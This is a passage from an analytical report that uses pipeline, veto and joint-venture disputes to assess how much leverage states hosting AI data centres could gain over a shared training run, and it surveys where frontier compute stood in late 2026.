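| South Stream, once Nord Stream was in place | €1.0bn | €2.3bn |

Nord Stream was worth building for its sponsors, but under Hubert and Cobanli's assumptions its extra capacity wasn't needed. Ukraine lost €1.3bn a year and Belarus €0.4bn, while competing producers in Norway and the Netherlands lost €1.6bn between them. The €1.5bn a year spent on the pipeline only changed how countries divided the existing gains. Spending on spare data centres purely to resist a host's demands would do the same. The second bypass was worth less than half as much as the first, so partners that already have one good alternative to a host should consider carefully whether to pay for another.

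Nord Stream opened in 2011. Russia cancelled South Stream in December 2014, after objections from the EU, and built a smaller line to Turkey, TurkStream, which opened in 2020. Nord Stream 2, a second pair of Baltic pipelines, was finished in 2021 but never entered service.

The bypasses weakened Ukraine, but Gazprom had to pay compensation for sending less gas through the country than it had promised. Its 2009 contract set a minimum of 110 billion cubic metres a year, and volumes fell below that as Gazprom moved gas to other routes. A Stockholm tribunal ruled against Gazprom in 2018, and in December 2019 it paid Naftogaz about $2.9bn. Arbitration can therefore compensate a partner eventually, but it cannot restore gas supplies during a winter shutoff.

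Nord Stream was meant to replace the gas route through Ukraine, but it stopped operating first. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and halted Nord Stream that summer, and explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream lines in September. Gas continued to cross Ukraine until 1 January 2025, when the transit contract expired and Ukraine declined to renew it. Nord Stream had protected Russia from disruption by transit countries, but not from sabotage or a breakdown in relations with its customers.

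### How far a training run resembles a pipeline

Delay gives the host of a shared run more leverage than it gives a transit country. South Sudan's oil stayed in the ground and could be sold later, whereas a half-trained model loses value as competitors improve theirs. According to Hubert and Cobanli, a new pipeline takes three to seven years to build and lasts about 40, so an exporter can reasonably wait for one, but the partners in a run that lasts months cannot wait that long.

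Hubert and Ikonnikova's weighting gives a rough idea of the difference. If a model loses half its value for every year of delay, a replacement site that takes two years to build would have a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.68 for the pipelines. A site that can take over in ten days would have a weight of 0.98. Partners who arrange a substitute before the run starts are therefore in nearly the same position as Russia would be if it could build pipelines instantly, while those who start looking after a halt have little more than their existing sites.

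Ukraine's reputation also suffered after 2009, and it stood to lose decades of transit revenue as gas moved to other routes. A state that expects to host only one training run has no such long-term revenue to lose.

Copying weakens a host's leverage, and this is the biggest difference between a shared training run and a gas pipeline. A checkpoint can be stored in several countries at once, whereas gas sent through Ukraine had to physically cross its territory. Partners with a readable copy and enough chips can therefore continue the run without the host at almost no extra cost. If they need the host's key share to read the copy, however, the host is like a transit country on the only route.

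Transit countries also lose their fees when they close a pipeline, but this restrains them only if the fees are large compared with what they hope to win. In 2009 Ukraine gave up about $6m a day in fees during a dispute over a gas bill of more than $8bn a year. A host that earns rent or taxes from a data centre would lose them by halting the run, but one that has only a key share might lose nothing. Idle chips also have many more alternative uses than an empty pipeline.

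Outsiders pressed for an end to the pipeline disputes. European gas companies pushed Gazprom to settle in 2009 while people in the Balkans went without heating, and the Security Council intervened in Sudan. Outsiders might feel much less urgency about a halted AI training run, because nobody would depend on an unfinished model for a necessity like heating. Some of them, including rival developers and people who think the run is dangerous, would be glad if it stayed halted.

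## What have members gained by blocking joint ventures and alliances?

A member of an alliance or joint venture can often block it by withholding a vote, a signature or an export permit, whereas a transit country stops the flow by closing a valve. The hosts of a shared training run could do any of these. Members have used such powers in recent disputes over an EU loan, NATO's expansion and two chip companies. Russia threatened to leave the International Space Station but stayed.

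### Hungary's veto of the loan to Ukraine

In December 2025 the EU's leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90bn over two years. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic let the plan through on condition that they paid nothing towards it. The other 24 members would borrow the money and pay about €3bn a year in interest (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*). But guaranteeing the loan required amending the EU's budget for 2021–27, as PISM's *The question of long-term EU support to Ukraine* explains, and every member had to consent to the amendment. Hungary could therefore still block the loan, even though it was paying nothing towards it.

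The dispute behind this was about oil. The Druzhba pipeline carries Russian crude across Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. The flow stopped on 27 January 2026 after what Ukraine described as a Russian drone attack, and Hungary accused Ukraine of deliberately delaying the repairs. Spike (2026), in *Hungary says it will block the EU’s $106 billion loan to Ukraine*, reports that Hungary's foreign minister announced on 20 February that it would block the loan until the oil returned. Hungary had already stopped sending diesel to Ukraine, and together with Slovakia it held up new sanctions on Russia. The minister accused Ukraine of blackmail. A month later António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, accused Hungary of blackmail (Euronews, 2026).

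In terms of the earlier stalling example, Hungary bore almost none of the loss from delay, which threatened Ukraine far more. *Oil for a loan*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, warned that Ukraine could run out of cash as early as June without the loan. Hungary had opted out of the loan, so it lost nothing when the loan was delayed, and it could import oil by sea through Croatia. The Croatian prime minister said that the Hungarian oil company MOL had ordered 13 tanker-loads by the EU summit in March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

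The EU had no ready way around Hungary's veto of the €90bn loan to Ukraine. European Pravda's *EU still has no "Plan B" for allocation of €90bn loan* (2026) cites officials in Brussels who said that none of the options looked legally viable. But the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, argued that alternatives existed and needed only political courage, according to Reuters' *EU has tools to bypass Hungary's Ukraine loan veto* (2026).

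Prime Minister Viktor Orbán made the dispute a theme of his re-election campaign and lost heavily on 12 April to Péter Magyar, who also wanted the oil. On 21 April Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced that the pipeline was ready. Oil was flowing by 23 April, when the EU gave the loan final approval, about two months after Hungary announced the veto. The sanctions also passed.

Hungary got back the oil it had been receiving until January, under a transit agreement that runs until the end of 2029. It might have got the oil back without the veto. Zelensky had publicly promised in March to repair the pipeline within six weeks, according to Ukrinform's *Costa calls Orban's behavior unacceptable over blocking Ukraine loan*, and the work took about five. But he made that promise while the veto was in force, so it is weak evidence of what Ukraine would have done otherwise. OSW suspects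 that Ukraine had hoped to use the damage to end the transit for good, and gave up because it needed the loan and Magyar wanted the oil too. If so, the veto probably helped Hungary, but it didn't help Orbán, because the oil returned only after the election.

An earlier veto is just as hard to judge. In December 2023 Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine, but he refused to approve €50bn in aid, as Portfolio's *EU member states mulling three options to circumvent Hungarian veto* (2023) recounts. He approved the aid seven weeks later. The day before the December summit, the European Commission had released €10.2bn it had been withholding from Hungary. The Commission said Hungary had met its conditions on judicial independence, while critics in the European Parliament called the money a payoff. Both could be partly right, because an institution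 that expects to need a country's vote has a reason to judge that country's reforms generously.

### Sweden's entry into NATO

Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. All 30 existing members had to ratify each application, and all but Turkey and Hungary had done so by the end of September. Finland joined the following April, but Sweden did not join until 7 March 2024, almost 22 months after it applied.

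In return for approving Sweden's entry to NATO, Turkey wanted Sweden to act against Kurdish groups that Turkey regards as terrorists, hand over people it accused of terrorism and lift restrictions on arms exports. Sweden and Finland accepted much of this in a memorandum signed in Madrid in June 2022. Sweden eased its arms restrictions that September, and from June 2023 it made taking part in a terrorist organisation a crime. Turkey still did not ratify. By late 2023 its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, was openly linking the vote to a purchase of American F-16 fighter jets. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's membership on 23 January 2024, and three days later the US government notified Congress of a $23bn sale.

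Some of this would probably have happened without Turkey's veto. Turkey had asked for the jets in October 2021, before Sweden applied, and the Biden administration already supported the sale. A few senior members of Congress were holding it up, so Turkey's delay seems to have won it earlier approval to buy the jets. Sweden had also begun the constitutional change behind its terrorism law before it applied to NATO. The end of the arms restrictions is easier to credit to Turkey's veto. The Swedish government did not have the power to deliver extraditions. In December 2022 Sweden's Supreme Court blocked the extradition of Bülent Keneş, a journalist whom Erdoğan had named in public.

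Sweden had no F-16s to offer, but Turkey could demand them from the United States because Washington wanted Sweden in NATO. A host that threatened to halt a shared training run could likewise make demands of whichever partner most wanted the model finished, even if that partner had no part in the original dispute.

Hungary's aims were vaguer. Its politicians complained that Swedes had insulted Hungarian democracy, and its government repeatedly promised not to be the last to ratify. While Turkey was also holding out, Hungary's delay made no difference to when Sweden could join and attracted less pressure. After Turkey ratified, Hungary held out alone for 34 more days. On 23 February 2024 Sweden's prime minister visited Budapest and agreed to sell Hungary four Gripen fighter jets. Hungary's parliament ratified three days later. Hungary already leased 14 Gripens and had to pay for the new ones,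 so it could probably have bought them without the delay, and its main gain may have been the prime minister's visit.

Sweden could tolerate a delay in joining NATO partly because it had other protection. Britain had promised in May 2022 to help if Sweden were attacked, and several other allies offered similar assurances. These promises were weaker than NATO's mutual defence guarantee, but they reduced the concessions Turkey and Hungary could demand for their votes.

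### Arm China and the company seal

Arm is the British company whose designs are in most smartphone processors. In 2018 it sold a majority of its Chinese business to local investors, creating a joint venture called Arm China. In June 2020 the venture's board voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, after an investigation found that he had failed to disclose conflicts of interest. Wu refused to leave, and according to TechNode (2022), he effectively kept control of the company by taking its seal, a stamp that authorises official documents in China.

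Arm owned 47.3% of the venture and the Chinese investment firm Hopu owned 36%, according to Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm’s China JV Rages On*. Together they held 83% but could not remove its chief executive, Wu. He argued that the board had called its meeting improperly, and he remained the company's registered legal representative, the person whom Chinese law recognises as acting for it. eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO* describes how Wu reportedly hired guards to keep Arm's executives and the directors out of the building, and how Arm could not audit the business.

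Arm China continued to operate, but the dispute complicated two much larger deals. Arm's Japanese owner, SoftBank, first tried to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40bn and then planned to list it on a stock exchange. Regulators' objections were the main reason the Nvidia sale failed, though eeNews Analog suggests that Arm China may have contributed. Before the listing, Arm moved most of its stake in the venture to SoftBank, so Arm no longer had to include the venture's accounts in its own.

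The block ended after 22 months. On 28 April 2022 the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative, Liu Renchen, and issued him a new seal and business licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*. Liu had strong local connections, as a member of the city's political advisory committee and deputy head of a research institute there. International Business Times' *Arm China Opposes Board's Move To Oust CEO* reported that staff still rejected SoftBank's control and demanded "independent development" in a letter that Arm China claimed more than 430 employees had signed. They partly got their way, as Arm warned investors when it listed its shares in 2023 that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China.

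Wu gained almost two years in charge. He was not a state, but the officials who kept the company register could have settled the matter much sooner, and they could let it continue without making a demand or admitting to taking sides. The host of a shared run could likewise stay neutral while two managers both claimed to run the local data centre or to hold its key share. The other members might never learn whether the host was following its usual procedures or waiting for an offer.

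### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes cheap, simple chips that switch lights and motors on and off. It supplies about 40% of what the European car industry needs, according to Bruegel's *The Nexperia crisis* (2025). The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia made silicon wafers in Europe and sent many of them to China, where workers cut them up, packaged the chips and tested them. The European and Chinese operations therefore depended on each other. A plant in Dongguan handled about 70% of all shipments, according to the head of the Chinese unit, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

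The dispute began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to the foreign firms they controlled, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister invoked a law last used in 1952, which let him block transfers of Nexperia's assets and technology. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, had been improperly moving money and know-how to a foreign entity. Nexperia's other managers brought a separate case, in which an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put almost all the voting rights under an independent administrator.

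On 4 October China restricted exports of chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Volkswagen and Volvo warned that factories might have to close. Wingtech insisted that any deal to restart exports must include Zhang's return, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia's Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025). At the end of October the United States agreed, in a wider trade deal with China, to suspend its new rule for a year. China lifted its restrictions on 9 November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November.

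China gained less than this sequence suggests. The Dutch government could reinstate the order, and it could not give Wingtech what it wanted most, Zhang's reinstatement, because the court had suspended him. In February 2026 the court upheld its measures and ordered an investigation because it found good reason to doubt that management had run Nexperia properly (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). The American suspension mattered more to China but covered thousands of companies. China had also used its control of rare earths to press for that suspension, so the chip ban may have added little.

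Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese sides continued to block each other after their governments had relaxed their measures. The Chinese unit had stopped following instructions from the Netherlands in October 2025. In its *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accused the unit of refusing to pay for wafers, taking company seals without good reason and directing customers' payments to unauthorised bank accounts. The Dutch side stopped supplying wafers to the Dongguan plant, and according to Lawfare, European carmakers did not find a way round the shortage until January 2026.

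More than a year later the company is still split. The Dutch side has installed enough packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines for about 55 billion chips a year, half of what the whole company used to ship. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) puts the Dutch side's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $389m. That is about three-quarters of the quarterly average in 2024, when the figures still included the Chinese units. According to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026), the Chinese side announced in August that it had built a domestic wafer supply for two of its main product lines after 330 days of disruption.

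Both sides have had large losses. Nexperia recorded $1.18bn in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026 because it can no longer count most of Nexperia's sales as its own, and its shares have fallen by more than 70% this year.

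The courts have deepened the split. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May for 8bn yuan ($1.2bn), and in August the court froze 2.1bn yuan of assets. Nexperia has responded with a $2bn claim in the Netherlands (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300m (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and insists that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). If members of a shared training run sued one another in their home courts, each might similarly win a judgment that the other side's courts ignored.

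Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks a reunion is possible, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026), but he also said the Dutch side had gained business from customers who want a supply chain independent of China. Each half is building what it used to get from the other, so the quasi-rent that made the company worth fighting over is disappearing.

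### The International Space Station

The International Space Station has survived worse relations between its main partners than Nexperia did, although either the United States or Russia could make the station unusable. The American section supplies electricity to the Russian one and has the large gyroscopes that keep the station pointing the right way. The Russian section and the cargo ships that dock there have the main engines, which raise the station's orbit as air resistance slowly lowers it and take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit.

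When the United States imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the head of Russia's space agency, Dmitry Rogozin, publicly asked who would save the International Space Station from an uncontrolled fall to Earth. In April he made lifting the sanctions a condition for normal cooperation, and in July his successor, Yuri Borisov, announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. The station kept operating throughout. An American astronaut returned on a Russian capsule in March 2022, and in July the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crews without payment. The next year Russia agreed to stay until 2028, although the sanctions were still in place.

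Mutual dependence is a plausible explanation, because Russia behaved differently where it had less to lose. In March 2022 its space agency refused to launch 36 satellites for OneWeb, an internet company, unless the British government sold its stake in the company. Britain refused and Russia carried out its threat. OneWeb never got the satellites back and recorded a loss of $229m on the episode, but it completed its network within about a year using American and Indian rockets. Russia lost a customer, whereas ending cooperation on the space station would have meant losing its entire human spaceflight programme, because its cosmonauts had nowhere else to go.

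But the two halves of Nexperia also needed each other, and they split. One difference is that a break would have hurt the station's partners sooner. Nexperia estimated that its Chinese unit had enough wafers and finished chips for several months, and the Dutch side could sell wafers directly to customers, so both had an income while they looked for replacements. Neither section of the station could operate for long without the other, and crews from both countries were on board. Another difference is that Wingtech and the Dutch managers each wanted to run the same company, while neither Russia nor the United States was trying to take over the other's part of the station.

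Russia raised its prices despite this dependence. After the space shuttle retired in 2011, the United States could reach the station only by buying seats on Russian capsules. NASA's inspector general found that the price of a seat had risen from about $21m in 2006 to about $82m a decade later. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase. Russia's leverage ended when the American company SpaceX began carrying astronauts in 2020, and the crew exchange of 2022 involved no payment. The United States has also reduced its dependence on Russian engines. An American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in June 2022, though by much less than Russian ships usually do.

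A shared run would be most like the station if each host held part of the model and needed the others every day. The station's history suggests that such hosts might rarely halt the run but could still raise their prices. If each host had a full copy, the run would be more like OneWeb's network, which could continue after a partner left.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could block it | What the demand concerned | Who stood to lose more from delay | Way round the block |
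|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to Ukraine | Hungary | Oil | Ukraine | None ready |
| Sweden and NATO | Turkey and Hungary | Kurdish groups, arms sales, Swedish criticism | Sweden | Promises from individual allies |
| Arm China | The chief executive, while officials left him registered | Control of the company | Arm and SoftBank | Moving Arm's stake to SoftBank |
| Nexperia | Both governments and both halves of the company | Control of the company | Both halves | New suppliers, after about a year |
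| Space station | Russia and the United States | Sanctions | Both | Very limited in 2022 |

In the disputes over votes, the blocking states raised issues that had little to do with the loan or with Sweden. This made their demands look like extortion, but also made them possible to satisfy. Ukraine could restore the oil and the United States could sell the jets without giving up what each wanted. The disputes over Arm China and Nexperia were harder to settle because both sides wanted the same thing. A host that asks for lower steel tariffs may therefore be easier to deal with than one that wants to choose the company that trains the model.

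Russia failed to use the space station to get sanctions lifted, because no space agency had the power to lift them. Many governments had imposed the sanctions in response to a war, and they valued that policy far more than the station. A host can expect to win a concession on another issue only if the concession would harm its partners less than the halt would.

The harm a member suffers from delay explains Hungary's boldness over the loan better than it explains the other cases. Wingtech suffered badly and did not back down, perhaps because it expected to lose even more by accepting the Dutch court's measures. It had paid over 30bn yuan for Nexperia and stood to lose control of it permanently. Partners who expect a host to be restrained by its own losses from a halt should compare those losses with what the host would lose by giving in.

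The alternatives also differed in whether they made the partnership less valuable. Promises from Britain and other allies made Sweden safer while it waited to join NATO, without making membership less attractive. Nexperia's new factories and suppliers replaced its partner, which reduced both the partner's leverage and the benefit of settling the dispute. Spare sites that let a shared training run continue without one host could do the same, especially if that host used the time to develop its own model.

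Several blockers can be harder to move than one, and not only because each may want a payment. Hungary faced few consequences for delaying Sweden's entry into NATO while Turkey was also refusing. China and the Netherlands both relaxed their restrictions on Nexperia in November 2025, but chips did not flow normally because the two halves of the company still had their own reasons not to cooperate. Similarly, the partners in a halted run might satisfy a host government and then find that the company operating the data centre also wanted something.

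### Threats that leave no record

All these disputes became public, so they are a poor guide to how often threats succeed. Suppose that members of various partnerships make 100 demands backed by a threat to block something. Twenty become public and ten of those succeed, so an outsider sees a success rate of 50%. The true rate would be 80% if the partners quietly gave in to 70 of the other 80 demands, but only 20% if they gave in to 10.

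The Fisher Body case gives some reason to expect that many threats succeed without becoming public. People might never have seen the rising price of seats on Russian capsules as leverage if NASA's inspector general had not published it. But some threats also fail without becoming public, as when a minister hints at a veto, gets no response and drops the subject.

A better method is to count everyone who could have blocked a decision, not only those who did. Only two of NATO's 30 members held up Sweden's accession for long. Croatia's president, Zoran Milanović, also called for a veto, over the electoral law in neighbouring Bosnia, but the decision belonged to parliament, which ratified in July 2022. This count leaves out any favours that allies received for ratifying promptly, but it suggests that most states with a veto do not use it openly, at least when they want the project to succeed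 and their allies are watching.

The hardest cases to count are partnerships that governments never form because they fear a partner's veto. Duplicate systems are sometimes indirect evidence of these cases. The EU spent more than €10bn on Galileo, its own satellite navigation network, partly because the United States could switch off or degrade GPS. GPS was free, and the United States had not cut Europe off from it, so a list of past disputes would not show why Europe spent the money. A government that trains its own model instead of joining a shared run might have the same fear, but it could just as easily cite national pride or jobs.

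## How much leverage do states that host AI data centres have today?

A government can threaten to switch off only the hardware on its own territory, and at the end of 2026 very little frontier AI hardware is outside the United States and China. The Gulf states have announced some of the largest AI data centres in the world but have so far built only a small part of them.

### Where the largest clusters are

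The three largest AI data centres with known capacity are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers, Colossus 2 has 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. The five sites with the largest planned capacity are also in the United States. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A data centre can run many jobs at once, so the largest site may not host the largest training run.

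Nobody seems to have published a count of the computing power that frontier developers have outside their home countries, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) offers a basis for a rough upper limit. In its dataset of 500 systems, the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Local companies, universities and governments owned some of that 10%. Since nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, they probably had less than a tenth of the total abroad.

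The European Union had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Australia and South Korea have no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. Both are founders in Forethought's proposal, which would put half of the project's computers outside the United States. The founders would have to build most of that half before the project could train at frontier scale. Until then, several of them would have votes and key shares but little hardware to switch off.

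### What the Gulf states have built

In May 2025 the presidents of the United Arab Emirates and the United States attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30bn, 1-gigawatt cluster.

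The first two buildings of the UAE–US AI Campus were complete by December 2026 (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). They will have 200 megawatts of capacity, about a fifth of what New Carlisle has now. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular use. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a model there.

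Saudi Arabia's campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, is further behind. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that the two companies had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts.

The table compares these sites with the largest American ones and with two Huawei sites in China, whose figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). The Gulf figures are announced capacities, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

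| Site | Country | Status in late 2026 | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | United States | 1,037 MW operating | 1,925 MW |
| Colossus 2 | United States | 946 MW operating | 1,531 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | 824 MW operating | 824 MW |
| Huawei Wuhu | China | 197 MW operating | 453 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 MW operating | 351 MW |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | 200 MW entering commissioning | 1,000 MW |
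| Oxagon | Saudi Arabia | First 100 MW under construction | 1,500 MW |

After Iranian attacks on the Gulf, officials began to consider spreading the later phases of the Abu Dhabi project across the country and putting some facilities underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would protect the project against missiles, but the UAE's own government could still halt it.

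### How a host's leverage could grow

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states may gain "structural leverage" over American decisions if American AI companies come to depend on foreign data centres. A host might use this leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and the companies would find it hard to escape because relocation is so expensive. This is the obsolescing bargain applied to data centres. Brookings compares the situation with Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, but doubts that AI data centres will ever be as concentrated. The paper sets out questions for further research and cites no case of a host using such leverage.

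The Carnegie study's financial model suggests that the leverage could appear suddenly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a planned 100-megawatt data centre in the United States a year late would reduce its lifetime value by about $550m, or $46m for each month of delay. The loss is fairly small because the chips, the most expensive part, usually arrive at the end of construction, and because the owner still earns most of the revenue later. Once the site is running at full capacity, it brings in nearly $200m a month, so a shutdown costs about four times as much as an equally long delay before opening, and the idle chips continue to age.

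If those figures also hold in Abu Dhabi, closing the first 200 megawatts would cost nearly $400m a month in lost revenue, and closing the full gigawatt would cost nearly $2bn a month. G42 would presumably bear some of that loss, which gives the UAE a reason not to close the site. But the UAE can't yet threaten most of this loss, because most of the chips haven't arrived.

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, published shortly before the war with Iran, describes the relationship between American companies and the Gulf states as "asymmetric interdependence". The companies would rely on the Gulf's cheap energy and capital to expand quickly, while the Gulf states would rely on advanced American chips and software to diversify away from oil. CSIS notes that no state can control computing power from one place as it might control an oilfield, because a data centre needs chips, software and energy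 from different suppliers.

The Gulf states' current capacity is hard to reconcile with CSIS's description of them as "increasingly indispensable" to the expansion of AI, though that description may become accurate. On 1 November 2026 alone, Epoch AI recorded an increase of 206 megawatts at Abilene, slightly more than the UAE has built in the first phase of its campus.

### Chip licences, operators and spare capacity

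The UAE, a host state, has made the clearest concessions in the Gulf deals so far. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, The Straits Times reports. When the US government approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and Humain in late 2025, it required both companies to meet strict security and reporting conditions, according to CSIS.

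Export licensing gives the United States the most leverage over chips that it has not yet let out of the country. In Abu Dhabi, the first 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned campus, so the UAE would risk the other 96% by using the first buildings to extort its partners. This protection will weaken as deliveries near completion, but it will not vanish, because the host will still want newer chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a host cut off from new hardware would soon have an outdated site.

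Withholding licences would also hurt American companies that were counting on the capacity. The host could turn to China, which CSIS considers a viable alternative for the Gulf states even though Chinese chips are less advanced. A threat to end all chip sales over a minor dispute might therefore not be believable, but a threat to delay the next shipment might be.

American companies also operate many of the data centres in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. Among projects described as having AI uses, their share by value was 56%.

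These are rough estimates. The dataset includes planned projects, uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, and ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. American companies therefore had about three-quarters of the value of projects with known operators, and their share of the total could be well above 48%.

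International law lets a state claim authority over its own companies abroad, so the US could order an American operator to shut down its machines or refuse the host's officials access. But the US can't make the host's grid supply electricity. Control of the operator therefore helps the US more against a host that wants to seize a data centre than against one that wants to close it. It also means that either government could order a training run there to stop.

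Gulf states are considering "digital embassies", which would place a foreign company's data and systems under the law of the company's home country. This might remove the host's legal grounds for giving orders to the operator, but the host would still physically control the site's surroundings.

Computing capacity at home protects more directly against a halt. Suppose OpenAI trained one model across Abilene and the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, with 40 days of work left and a readable checkpoint in Texas. If both sites did the same amount of work per megawatt, losing Abu Dhabi would delay the model by about 10 days, plus the time needed to restart. With the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, the delay would be about 49 days, because that site would supply more than half of the computing power. If the run also used the 1,750 megawatts that OpenAI plans to have in New Mexico, the delay would fall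 to about 16 days.

The UAE's leverage over such a run would thus depend as much on construction in the United States as in Abu Dhabi. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 22 in the UAE, leaving aside any delay from the war. A replacement begun during a dispute would therefore come too late for the run in progress. American construction could also slow, because some counties have already imposed moratoriums on new data centres and several states are considering them, according to Brookings.

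### The American order of June 2026

The United States can also deny other countries the use of finished models. On 12 June 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security found no precedent for one this broad.

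Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

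Both were unusual grounds for a worldwide ban. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also advised that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the required procedure and what evidence it had.

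Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was the danger of the models reaching Chinese, Russian or other hostile users, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

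There is no public sign that Washington demanded anything from foreign governments in return for restoring access, but it did obtain commitments from Anthropic. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three: the company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some new models and computing power for testing and research.

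This partly resembles hold-up, because the government blocked a product the company had already paid to develop, and the company then made new commitments. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. But most of the commitments concerned the danger the government had named, and Anthropic describes some as a continuation of work it was already doing. A sincere safety halt could have ended the same way. The public evidence doesn't show whether officials wanted the commitments before they issued the order.

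On 26 June the government let a group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

Allied governments had received no exemption. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing access weakened their cyber capabilities. A European Commission spokesman objected that Europe was a trusted partner (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). French president Emmanuel Macron used the G7 summit to discuss access through "trusted partners" with other leaders and the heads of AI companies (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European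 Parliament, wanted the EU to pool its computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). The cut-off gave some allies a reason to want a joint project that the United States could not switch off.

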